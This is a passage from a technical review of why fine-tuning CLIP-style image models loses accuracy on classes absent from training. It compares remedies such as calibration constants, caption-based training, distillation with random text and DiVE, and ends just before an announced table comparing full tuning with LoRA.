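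In the invented example of a model fine-tuned on dogs and cats, the airplane photograph has logits of 23 for dog, 21 for airplane and 15 for cat after fine-tuning, so the model answers "dog". Adding $\gamma = 3$ raises the airplane logit to 24, and the answer becomes "airplane". The dog photograph has logits of 33 for dog, 20 for cat and 19 for airplane. The same addition raises its airplane logit to 22, so the answer stays "dog". Any $\gamma$ between 2 and 14 gives the right answer for both photographs.

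The constant $\gamma$ cannot change how the absent classes rank against each other, so if "ship" had outscored "airplane" on the airplane photograph, no value of $\gamma$ would have corrected the prediction. The correction therefore also tests the explanation, because it can work only if the model still ranks the absent classes well.

Researchers working on zero-shot learning proposed this trick in 2016 under the name calibrated stacking. Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to models trained on some categories of animals, birds or scenes and tested on others. The constant they needed grew once they let training update the image encoder. On the animals, accuracy on the untrained classes also dropped by 10%, which they attributed to the encoder losing useful patterns. But biased outputs explain their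 ablation at least as well. With only untrained classes as candidates, updating the encoder raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 66.4% on the animals and from 64.1% to 72.6% on the birds. This evidence is indirect because they had chosen classes that the encoder's ImageNet labels did not cover, so the encoder had less to forget.

### Choosing the constant without absent-class images

The user has no labelled images of absent classes in the new style, so Mai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate $\gamma$ from the training data. One is the average logit gap. Before fine-tuning, the incorrect classes get similar logits whether they belong to the trained group or the absent group, but afterwards the incorrect trained classes get higher logits. For each training image, the method subtracts the average logit of the absent classes from the average logit of the incorrect trained classes, and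 $\gamma$ is the mean of these differences over all training images. For the dog photograph above, the difference is $20 - 19 = 1$, which would be too small to correct the airplane's classification.

Pseudo cross-validation simulates the real problem by dividing the trained classes into two groups, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on one group, and finding the constant that balances accuracy on both. Mai and colleagues repeat this with three different divisions, then apply the constant to the model fine-tuned on all the trained classes. This requires three extra fine-tuning runs, whereas using the average logit gap requires none.

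Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the trained classes, then on the absent classes, with all classes as candidates. The researchers chose the "best constant" using the test data, so it is an upper limit and not something a user could apply.

| Method | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB with CLIP | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5%, 23.8% | 59.3%, 57.4% | 61.8%, 65.5% |
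| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3%, 3.5% | 86.4%, 39.1% | 88.3%, 22.4% |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 62.1%, 23.1% | 83.9%, 43.5% | 78.2%, 66.6% |
| Ordinary, plus average logit gap | 80.3%, 30.5% | 85.3%, 48.2% | 87.7%, 44.9% |
| Ordinary, plus pseudo cross-validation | 60.1%, 54.0% | 47.1%, 67.8% | 82.3%, 63.1% |
| Ordinary, plus best constant | 73.6%, 47.6% | 75.6%, 62.8% | 79.1%, 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on all classes | 72.4%, 69.8% | 79.8%, 81.3% | 81.2%, 82.9% |

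With the best constant, absent-class accuracy is higher than before fine-tuning in all three benchmarks, and the trained classes keep most of their gains. This strongly supports the diagnosis. The correction is less developed as a practical remedy, especially for CLIP. The average logit gap corrects too little on VTAB, leaving absent-class accuracy 9 points below its level before fine-tuning. Pseudo cross-validation corrects too much, reducing overall accuracy from the uncorrected model's 62.8% to 57.4%, slightly below CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning.

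The right value also depends on how long training lasts. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports that a CLIP model's logits kept drifting from the original model's after accuracy on the trained classes had levelled off. Dabbah and El-Yaniv therefore recommend using several constants in turn as training progresses.

### Why absent classes can benefit

Mai and colleagues offer what they call a preliminary explanation, using a two-layer linear network much like the one Kumar and colleagues analysed. The encoder is a matrix $U$, and the features are $z = Ux$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image $x_i$. After one update with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch of $N$ images, the features of any other image $x$ become

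$$
z-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^\top x)\,g_i
$$

The inner product $x_i^\top x$ measures how similar the two images are, so the features of an absent-class image move mostly with those of the training images it resembles. Suppose the new style is sketches and the training data include wolves but not foxes. Fine-tuning on sketched wolves shifts their features, and the features of sketched foxes shift in the same direction. If sketching changes wolves and foxes similarly, the shift helps the model recognize both.

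Kumar and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same algebra because they considered the parts of an image that training leaves untouched. The optimistic reading assumes that the gradients mostly correct for the style. But gradients also separate the trained classes from one another, which moves images of absent classes too. This is how the airplane in the invented example drifted towards "dog".

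The classifier needs a separate explanation, since it too must keep the absent classes apart. For an absent class $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is

$$
\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_c}=p(c\mid x)\,z
$$

Every training image pushes the weights of every absent class away from that image's features. This lowers the logits of the absent classes, but it moves their weights in nearly the same direction, so their relations to one another change little. Mai and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among the classifier's weight vectors before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means no change. On the ImageNet variants, absent classes scored 0.999 and trained classes 0.969. On Office-Home, the scores were 0.998 and 0.979.

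When the classifier is frozen, only the encoder can lower the logits of classes absent from the fine-tuning data, and it has to do so by changing the features. This is a drawback of freezing the classifier, which Tu and colleagues recommend and CLIP users often do to keep text-derived categories. In Mai and colleagues' experiments on Office-Home, fine-tuning with a frozen classifier reduced nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes from 73.7% to 69.5%. Their networks were pretrained with ImageNet labels, so how far this result applies to CLIP is uncertain.

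### The minority-collapse prediction

Zhai and colleagues expected the opposite outcome for the absent classes. They started from a theorem about unbalanced training data that Fang and colleagues proved in 2021. Suppose some classes have $n_a$ training examples each and others only $n_b$. In a simplified model that treats the last layer's features as free variables, the weight vectors of any two minority classes $k$ and $k'$ become identical at the optimum as the imbalance grows:

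$$
w_k-w_{k'}\to 0\quad\text{as}\quad \frac{n_a}{n_b}\to\infty
$$

In minority collapse, the minority classes end up with the same weights. They then get the same logit for every image, so the model cannot tell them apart. Zhai and colleagues reasoned that a class absent from fine-tuning is a minority class with no examples. This makes the ratio of majority to minority examples infinite, so the absent classes should become indistinguishable.

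To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on half the classes of a dataset for 100 epochs, then on the other half for another 100. They did this with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. In all four, accuracy on the first half's training images dropped rapidly to zero once the second stage began. Restarting the optimiser at that point made no difference.

They took the drop as confirmation of minority collapse, but biased logits would explain it equally well. A model that had lost only the distinctions among old classes, and still answered with one of them, would sometimes be right by luck, so zero accuracy suggests that the model had stopped answering with old classes. The two accounts predict different accuracies when only the old classes are candidates, which the experiment did not measure. Minority collapse implies a fall to chance, which is 2% for the 50 absent classes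 of CIFAR-100. When Mai and colleagues measured this accuracy with CLIP, it rose from 72.2% to 78.8%. Their tests clearly favour biased logits over minority collapse for fine-tuning of ordinary length.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, help to explain why the theorem misleads here. They trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying some of the old images, and compared forgetting in the outputs with forgetting that a linear probe could detect. In pretrained networks the probe found almost none, even with very little replay, although the outputs forgot much more. Their theory does include minority collapse as the long-run fate of the classifier when there is no replay. It also predicts that weight decay slowly erases what the features still hold about old classes. Late in training, the mean feature vector of an old class shrinks after $t$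 further updates by the factor

$$
(1-\eta\lambda)^{t}
$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Mai and colleagues' settings for ImageNet-R were $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, with about 9,800 updates. The factor is then 0.999, or about 0.99 with an allowance for momentum, which speeds up the decay roughly tenfold. They used no weight decay at all for CLIP. On this rough calculation, fine-tuning stops long before erasure by weight decay matters.

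### Where the pattern weakens

Mai and colleagues mostly used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and on Office-Home the result held across a thousandfold range of learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The result was less robust with Adam and other adaptive optimisers. When the learning rate or weight decay was too high, the trade-off between trained and absent classes became noticeably worse, although small enough values restored the benefit. This matters for CLIP because AdamW is the usual choice. The CLIP experiments also used a learning rate one hundredth of that in Hwang and colleagues' harsh recipe.

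The gains shrink when the absent classes have little in common with the trained ones. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet-S sketches of only dogs, only mammals or only animals, so classes such as televisions and trucks were absent. Performance across the range of constants still improved, but by less than when they trained on a random half of the classes. Gains were also smaller when they trained on very few classes, especially on Office-Home.

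They left SVHN out of the VTAB experiments because CLIP classifies digits so poorly. Tu and colleagues had found that when labels such as "number plate" or "house number" were available, CLIP assigned them instead of a digit in about 60% of cases. The omission is reasonable, but Mukhoti and colleagues measured some of the worst damage to features on digits. Their probes tested other datasets, whereas the absent classes here share a dataset and a style with the trained ones, so both findings can be true.

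iWildCam, where the training and test photographs come from different periods, was the one benchmark that contradicted Mai and colleagues' findings. Accuracy on absent species fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Even when the classifier chose only among absent species, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, a loss that adding a constant to those species' scores cannot repair. Nearest-class-mean accuracy barely changed (32.0% to 31.8%), which suggests that the features still distinguished the species but no longer matched the classifier. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to seasonal change and migration, which make even the trained species look different by the time of the test.

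Some of the same researchers have since studied camera traps on a much larger scale. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected data from 546 cameras and used BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on living things. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on all the images a camera had taken so far and tested it on the next period. At 20 sites, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 53.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the original model. Updating only a small number of parameters, with a loss that compensates for rare species, raised the average to 82.2%. They also recommend adjusting the logits, interpolating weights, and choosing among models from different periods. Even with these corrections, accuracy stayed below that of a model trained on data from every period.

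## The view that class labels are too poor a training signal

A caption in CLIP's pretraining data may mention an animal, what it is doing and where it is, whereas a class label names only the animal. Han and colleagues blame this difference for the forgetting. Every meerkat photograph in the target dataset gets the same text, "a photo of a meerkat", so training pulls the embeddings of a meerkat on a dirt road and a meerkat in a zoo towards the same point. The loss does not penalise the encoder for losing what distinguishes the two pictures, although other tasks, such as recognising roads, may depend on it.

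A simplified calculation shows how captions could help. Suppose that training only attracts, so each image embedding $u$ moves to wherever its total similarity to its texts is highest. If the only text is the class name, with embedding $w$, all images of the class end up at $w$ and have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other. If image $i$ also has its own caption, with embedding $v_i$, the best position lies halfway between the two texts:

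$$
u_i=\frac{w+v_i}{\lVert w+v_i\rVert}
$$

As an invented example, suppose two captions each have a similarity of 0.7 with the class text and 0.5 with each other. The two images then end up with a similarity of 0.85, so some of the difference between them remains. This calculation ignores that the real loss also pushes images away from other texts.

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad labels, harmed zero-shot classification more than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of image but a hundred finer labels. This result fits the view that class labels are too poor a training signal.

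### Keeping the loss but not the captions

FLYP (finetune like you pretrain), the method of Goyal and colleagues, changes the form of the training signal without adding information. Each step takes a batch of labelled images and replaces every label with a sentence that names the category, chosen at random from a set of templates. It then applies CLIP's contrastive loss to the resulting pairs and updates both encoders. Writing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ for that loss and $t_{y_i}$ for the sentence made from label $y_i$, FLYP minimises

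$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(\{(x_i,\,t_{y_i})\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)
$$

The tuned model then classifies by comparing images with category names, just as the original does.

This loss appears flawed because it counts sentences from other images of the same category as wrong answers. This may also have worsened the forgetting that Zhai and colleagues found. In a batch of 512 ImageNet images, each image shares its category with about 0.5 others on average, so the problem hardly matters. In the tumour-detection benchmark PCAM, which has two categories, about half of the sentences counted as wrong are right. Yet when Goyal and colleagues removed the terms for these sentences from the loss, accuracy on PCAM fell by 1.3%.

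On ImageNet, FLYP reached 82.6%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its average on five ImageNet variants was 60.2% instead of 54.8%. Goyal and colleagues tested which parts of the method produced the gain. On iWildCam, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy while still training both encoders lowered the score by 2 points on the target and 0.6 under domain shift. Freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3 points. Using one template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet, so FLYP's advantage comes from something other than varied wording. This result is not evidence against richer captions, because the 80 templates add no detail about the picture. Goyal and colleagues attribute the advantage to matching the pretraining procedure as a whole and leave open why that should help.

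They measured domain shift, not categories outside the target dataset. On such categories, FLYP's advantage depends heavily on the target. After training on ImageNet, Han and colleagues' ten held-out benchmarks averaged 48.6% with FLYP and 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. But Suzuki and colleagues found averages of 45.1% and 44.6% when the target was FMoW's satellite images, and 51.0% and 50.2% when it was iWildCam. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning with cross-entropy retained more than FLYP on all three targets, and 13 points more on FMoW. Returning to the pretraining loss is therefore not enough to protect zero-shot ability. Han and colleagues would expect this, because FLYP's sentences give no information beyond the class name.

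### Adding captions to the class names

Han and colleagues' method, ARF (anchor-based robust finetuning), adds two sources of richer text to FLYP. One is an image-captioning model, BLIP2, which generates a description of every training image. For a picture labelled "meerkat", it produced "A meerkat standing on a dirty road."

The other source is CC3M (Conceptual Captions), a public collection of about three million image-caption pairs from the web. The original CLIP embeds each training image $x_i$ and all the CC3M captions $t_j$, and ARF finds the caption that lies closest:

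$$
k=\arg\max_{j}\; f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)
$$

It adds caption $k$ to the training data together with the picture that originally accompanied it. For the meerkat, this was a photograph of a pregnant meerkat resting in sand. Training minimises the sum of three contrastive losses:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(\text{images, class names})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(\text{images, generated captions})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(\text{retrieved pairs})
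$$

The second and third terms should stop the first from pulling images too close to their class text. Han and colleagues tested each addition separately after fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet:

| Training | ImageNet | Five ImageNet variants | Ten held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 68.3% | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.6% | 35.7% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 59.4% | 48.6% |
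| FLYP with generated captions | 82.6% | 60.7% | 54.3% |
| FLYP with retrieved pairs | 82.6% | 60.2% | 53.6% |
| ARF (both) | 82.7% | 61.3% | 55.6% |

The row for generated captions is the cleanest test of the view, because the training images are the same as in FLYP and only the text is richer. The captions removed 5.7 points of FLYP's 18-point loss, though they also brought in some outside knowledge, since BLIP2 learned from much other data. Retrieved pairs removed 5.0 points. Together the two removed only 7.0 points, so they must largely prevent the same losses, and 11 points remain.

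Better captions helped more. The ten-benchmark average was 54.0% with captions from BLIP, an older captioning model, and 55.6% with captions from BLIP2. When a language model, Vicuna, rewrote BLIP2's captions to make them more varied, the average rose to 56.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet and its variants did not improve. These differences are small but probably real, since Suzuki and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.3 points over three runs of similar methods.

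ARF preserved accuracy much better on some subjects than on others. It came within 1.5 points of CLIP's original accuracy on Caltech101's everyday objects and SUN397's scenes, but stayed 24 points below it on flower species and 21 points below it on car models. A general captioning model presumably produces captions like "a yellow flower" or "a red car" that rarely include the species or the car model, so they do little to preserve CLIP's ability to make those distinctions.

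*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) applies the same reasoning to adversarial training. Whereas TeCoA alters each training image to push it away from its class label, this method pushes the image away from a full caption, so that the model learns to resist changes to everything the caption describes.

Suzuki and colleagues unintentionally cast doubt on two parts of ARF, the generated captions and the search for pairs that resemble the target images. ARF's code was not public, so they built a substitute that omits both and adds a contrastive loss on CC3M pairs to FLYP. It averaged 58.1% on the ten benchmarks, 2.5 points more than ARF. Some of that gap may come from differences in implementation. But the search may also be a disadvantage, because pairs chosen for their likeness to ImageNet would cover fewer other subjects than the whole collection.

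### Preserving the old model's answers

Distillation is another way to bring more text into fine-tuning. It trains the model being fine-tuned to match the original model's answers, which need not be correct or even meaningful.

Ding and colleagues took this furthest with VR-LwF (learning without forgetting via replayed vocabulary). The method draws ten random words from CLIP's vocabulary and strings them together into a nonsense sentence. It makes 100 such sentences per batch and treats them as categories. The original model and the model in training each compute the probability of every sentence for each target image, and the loss penalises differences:

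$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\beta\sum_{s=1}^{100}p_s^{\text{old}}\log p_s^{\text{new}}
$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of sentence $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Ding and colleagues print the two probabilities in swapped places. Taken literally, that version would reward the new model for giving all its probability to whichever sentence the old model ranked first, so it is presumably a slip.)

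Nonsense text can work because CLIP depends more on which words a sentence contains than on their order. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the words of real captions, the original model ranked a correct caption first for 54% of images, compared with 69% when the captions were intact. The probabilities also constrain an image's embedding in far more dimensions than the label "dog" does. Similarities with 100 unrelated texts fix the embedding in roughly 100 of its 512 dimensions, and new sentences in later batches can cover others.

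In Ding and colleagues' experiment on 80 kinds of everyday object, training both encoders lowered zero-shot accuracy from 62.6% to 44.2%. VR-LwF, which uses random words in its penalty, kept it at 62.0% and reduced target accuracy only from 74.2% to 72.8%. Replacing the random words with the names of the 80 target categories, a real but narrow vocabulary, gave a lower zero-shot accuracy of 58.8%. Random words were less effective when only the image encoder was trained, raising zero-shot accuracy from 38.8% to 58.6%.

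Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, replaced the target images as well. Their method, ZSCL, uses a reference dataset of general images and a separate collection of texts. The images need no labels and do not have to match the texts. One distillation term compares how the old and new models distribute each image's probability over the texts, and the other compares how they distribute each text's probability over the images:

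$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}})
$$

"Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models" reports CLIP's average accuracy on datasets it had not yet been trained on, as it was fine-tuned on 11 datasets one after another. The original model scored 69.4%. Fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting lowered this to 44.6%, and adding distillation with 100,000 ImageNet images and captions from Conceptual Captions raised it to 58.9%. The full method, which also limits changes to the weights and averages them during training, reached 68.1%, so distillation accounts for about 61% of the recovery.

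Zheng and colleagues varied the texts and the images separately. When they varied one, the other came from ImageNet.

| Varied | Source | Accuracy on datasets not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Category names of the current dataset | 51.8% |
| Texts | 1,000 ImageNet category names | 56.8% |
| Texts | 1,000 random sentences | 58.7% |
| Texts | 13,000 Conceptual Captions sentences | 58.9% |
| Images | Flowers102 | 54.7% |
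| Images | CIFAR-100 | 55.2% |
| Images | The current dataset | 56.7% |
| Images | ImageNet | 56.8% |
| Images | Conceptual Captions | 57.2% |

Random sentences protected zero-shot ability almost as well as real captions, although they describe nothing. Accurate descriptions of each image help when the model learns from them directly, as in ARF, but a safeguard for zero-shot ability doesn't need them if it compares images with enough different texts. This suggests that class names are a poor signal because they are few and leave most of the embedding space unconstrained.

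### The objection from geometry

Suzuki and colleagues object that even captions constrain the embeddings too little. A contrastive loss requires each image to be closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. Many arrangements of the embeddings satisfy that, so fine-tuning can rearrange them even when it uses captions. On a measure that compares all pairwise similarities before and after training, where 1 means no change, FLYP scored 0.825, and adding CC3M pairs raised this only to 0.850.

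Their method, DiVE (difference vector equalization), keeps FLYP's loss and adds a constraint on reference pairs from CC3M. For the $j$-th pair, let $a_j$ be the shift in the image's embedding since the start of fine-tuning and $b_j$ the shift in the caption's:

$$
a_j=f_\theta(x_j)-f_{\theta_0}(x_j),\qquad b_j=g_\phi(t_j)-g_{\phi_0}(t_j)
$$

where $\phi$ stands for the text encoder's weights and $\phi_0$ for their original values. DiVE tries to make all these shifts the same vector. If every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them do not change, and for vectors of length one neither do the cosine similarities. (An identical shift would take most vectors slightly off length one. Suzuki and colleagues ignore this because the shifts they measured averaged between 0.0001 and 0.001.)

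Two losses enforce the constraint. The average vector loss compares every shift with a running average $m$, which takes 99% of its value from earlier batches. The pairwise vector loss compares each image's shift with that of its own caption. For a batch of $N$ reference pairs,

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big(\lVert a_j-m\rVert^2+\lVert b_j-m\rVert^2\big),\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\lVert a_j-b_j\rVert^2
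$$

DiVE multiplies their sum by 1,000 and adds it to FLYP's loss.

This example uses two reference pairs, a dog image and an airplane image, each with its caption, and embeddings of two numbers. The shifts below are invented and given in thousandths, and $m$ is the average of the four shifts.

| What moves | Dog image | Dog caption | Airplane image | Airplane caption | $m$ | Average loss | Pairwise loss |
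|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The dog pair | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Both images | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |

The pairwise loss does not detect the second case, where the dog pair moves relative to the airplane pair. The average loss detects both harmful cases but penalizes them equally. Images that drift away from their captions harm zero-shot classification more directly, and the pairwise loss adds an extra penalty for this drift. After training on ImageNet, the average across ten benchmarks was 62.9% with the average loss alone, 62.7% with the pairwise loss alone, and 63.7% with both.

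Suzuki and colleagues report these zero-shot accuracies for models fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Benchmark | Before | FLYP | ARF | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Flowers102 | 71.0% | 39.7% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| Food101 | 88.5% | 63.3% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| SUN397 | 65.3% | 52.6% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| DTD | 44.7% | 36.8% | 40.4% | 47.0% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 24.3% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 22.1% |
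| Stanford Cars | 64.7% | 32.3% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Oxford Pets | 89.0% | 77.2% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| EuroSAT | 55.3% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| UCF101 | 68.7% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| Average | 66.0% | 49.5% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

DiVE lost 2.3 points on average and still reached 82.5% on ImageNet. The figures in the ARF column come from Han and colleagues, so ARF's loss should be measured from their starting point of 66.6%, which makes it 11 points. DiVE did equally well when trained on other datasets, averaging 65.3% across the ten benchmarks after iWildCam and 65.1% after FMoW. It was also slightly more accurate than FLYP on both of those datasets. With the larger ViT-L/14, training on ImageNet lowered the average from 72.7% to 70.1% with DiVE and to 55.4% with FLYP.

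It is less clear that the common shift explains this success. Suzuki and colleagues contrast DiVE with SnD (select and distill), which requires the shift of each reference image to be zero and averaged 54.4%. They conclude that zero is too strict because embeddings need some freedom to move. But the methods also differ in other ways. SnD's penalty had a weight of 1 and DiVE's had a weight of 1,000, and SnD did not constrain the captions. Suzuki and colleagues add that a stronger SnD penalty protects zero-shot accuracy better but severely lowers accuracy on ImageNet, which supports their conclusion. However, if the average shift really is no more than 0.001, it can change a cosine similarity by only about 0.002, so DiVE also leaves the reference embeddings very little freedom.

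One of their own variants points the same way. It replaces each shift with the cosine similarity between an embedding's old and new positions. For vectors of length one,

$$
\lVert a_j\rVert^2 = 2-2\,f_\theta(x_j)\cdot f_{\theta_0}(x_j)
$$

so this variant controls how far embeddings move but not in which direction. It averaged 61.7%. Of DiVE's 14.2-point gain over FLYP, 12.2 points therefore do not require the shifts to agree in direction.

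### Whether training on captions prevents forgetting

Fine-tuning on rich captions can also reduce zero-shot accuracy, which suggests that poor labels are not the whole cause. In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on CC3M images, each paired with its original web caption and a long AI-written caption split into about four pieces. Average zero-shot accuracy on 11 benchmarks fell from 69.6% to 66.1%, even though they updated only some of the layers, which should limit the damage.

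The losses were again in specialised subjects. Accuracy dropped by 9.6 points on flower species, 8.8 on car models and 5.9 on aircraft models, but rose by 3.6 points on scenes. Retrieval improved from an average of 74.0% to 81.6%. Rich captions thus improved the model on what they described but did not prevent losses elsewhere. A loss of 3.5 points is small compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, but the captions may not be the reason, because the model, the data and the trained layers all differ. Tran and colleagues reduced the loss to about one point by keeping the original layers in the model and learning how much to rely on them for each input.

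Further training can harm zero-shot classification even when it uses ordinary web captions, much like those CLIP learned from. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) reports that continuing contrastive training on DFN-12M, a filtered set of web image-text pairs, with two standard methods significantly lowered both zero-shot classification and retrieval. Its proposed remedy starts with a stage that gathers the optimiser's running averages of past gradients and passes them to the fine-tuning stage. This produced a large gain. Some of the damage may therefore come from restarting the optimiser without its history, which would do harm however rich the text is.

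### Whether outside data are necessary

ARF, ZSCL and DiVE all need images from outside the target dataset. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest that synthetic images might serve instead. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) objects more broadly to methods that use external priors and data engineering. It proposes a regulariser based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the original model's features into many components, few of which are active for any one image. The regulariser discourages the loss of those components during fine-tuning.

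Outside images also increase training time and memory use. In Suzuki and colleagues' ImageNet runs, DiVE took 59 minutes per epoch, compared with 36 for FLYP, and used 2.7 times as much memory.

Several results show that a model can avoid most forgetting while still training on class labels. The feature penalty LDIFS eliminated the average drop in zero-shot performance over nine targets using only target images and category names, and VR-LwF used target images with random words. Training on class labels therefore does not make forgetting inevitable. The labels do not limit changes to the model's features, but a separate constraint can.

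Using outside images can still make the constraint interfere less with learning the current dataset. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on later datasets was almost the same whether distillation used the current dataset's images (56.7%) or ImageNet images (56.8%). But average accuracy on all 11 datasets at the end of the sequence was 80.2% with the current dataset's images and 83.0% with ImageNet. This is probably because a penalty on the current dataset's images discourages the changes the model needs to learn that dataset.

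A useful reference set has to be varied, but not necessarily large. When Zheng and colleagues drew their reference images from only ten ImageNet categories instead of 1,000, accuracy on later datasets fell from 56.8% to 53.8%. Cutting the number of images from 100,000 to 1,000 made almost no difference (56.3%). DiVE depended more on size. Its zero-shot average was 55.2% with the 8,000 images of Flickr8K as reference data, 62.2% with the 118,000 images of COCO Captions, and 63.7% with CC3M. Larger collections usually cover more subjects, so this comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of variety.

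These studies do not show whether LDIFS or DiVE protects zero-shot ability better. The nine LDIFS targets did not include ImageNet, for which Suzuki and colleagues give their fullest results.

### Reference data that resemble the benchmarks

Outside data also make forgetting harder to measure. If the reference data contain the subjects that a benchmark tests, the model trains on them during fine-tuning, and its score may reflect new learning as well as retention.

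The risk is greater with contrastive training on true captions than with distillation. Distillation copies the original model's answers, including its mistakes, so it can do little to raise accuracy above the original level. True captions can teach the model something new, as Tran and colleagues' 3.6-point gain on SUN397 shows: CC3M images with detailed captions can improve CLIP's recognition of scenes. ARF also trains on CC3M pairs, so its good result on scenes may come partly from what the model learned from those pairs.

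To guard against this, Zheng and colleagues used Conceptual Captions images instead of ImageNet images as reference data in one set of experiments, which split CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet into successive tasks. They used ImageNet images in the 11-dataset sequence, although ImageNet overlaps with Caltech101, CIFAR-100 and Oxford Pets.

The comparison of image sources offers some reassurance. CIFAR-100 and Flowers102 gave the lowest averages as reference data even though both are among the 11 datasets, so resemblance to one benchmark evidently did not make up for a lack of variety. This is only a partial test, because an average over many datasets could hide a gain on the one that matches the reference data.

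Benchmarks where the reference data give no advantage are a stricter test of DiVE. When Tran and colleagues trained on CC3M, accuracy fell on flowers, cars and aircraft, so exposure to CC3M is unlikely to explain good results on those benchmarks. DiVE retained 93% of CLIP's accuracy on flowers, 86% on cars and 91% on aircraft, while ARF retained 66%, 68% and 51%.

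## The view that the size and place of the update decide the loss

Standard fine-tuning recipes may cause forgetting simply because they change too many weights by too much. If so, a lower learning rate or a smaller set of trainable weights would prevent most of it, whatever the labels, and added feature penalties, richer captions and outside images may be unnecessary. Hwang and colleagues found that a gentler recipe removed most of the loss under domain shift, which gives this view some support.

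### Why a lower learning rate can help

Stochastic gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times a gradient estimated from one batch. The estimate equals the true gradient plus a random error, whose variance we can call $\sigma^2$. Over $T$ steps the errors add up like a random walk, so the squared distance they contribute is about

$$
T\eta^2\sigma^2=\eta\,(\eta T)\,\sigma^2
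$$

Progress on the target dataset depends mostly on $\eta T$, because halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If $\eta T$ stays fixed, lowering $\eta$ proportionally reduces the random movement but not the movement caused by the true gradients, so at some point a lower rate stops helping.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that small models trained on English and then on Spanish forgot less English when fine-tuned at lower learning rates, comparing models at the same Spanish loss. Each further reduction in the rate helped less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) recommends the lowest rate that does not reduce accuracy on the target task.

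The timing of large steps may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting that a single step can cause. The bound is proportional to

$$
\eta\sqrt{L}
$$

where $L$ is the current training loss. Its schedule therefore uses a low rate while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. The same bound may help to explain why training the classifier first protects the features, since the loss is then already low when the encoder starts to move.

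### Xia's comparison of full tuning and LoRA

Xia mainly wanted to find internal signals that predict forgetting, but the experiment also varied the learning rate and the set of trainable weights. Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, Oxford Pets, DTD (textures) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each dataset was used with two training methods, four learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001, and three random seeds, for a total of 96 runs.

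Full tuning updated every weight in the image encoder. LoRA added rank-8 corrections to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which pass information between image patches. Both methods also trained the encoder's final projection and a linear classifier, and left the text encoder frozen. The training sets had only 1,480 to 1,880 images, so six epochs with batches of 32 came to about 280 to 350 updates.

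With full tuning on EuroSAT, raising the learning rate from the lowest to the highest value cut retention on CIFAR-100 from 55.0% to 3.7%, which is close to guessing. But even at the lowest rate, CLIP lost almost half of its original accuracy.

The choice of trainable weights mattered more. The table compares the two methods at the learning rates that gave the best validation accuracy on each target.

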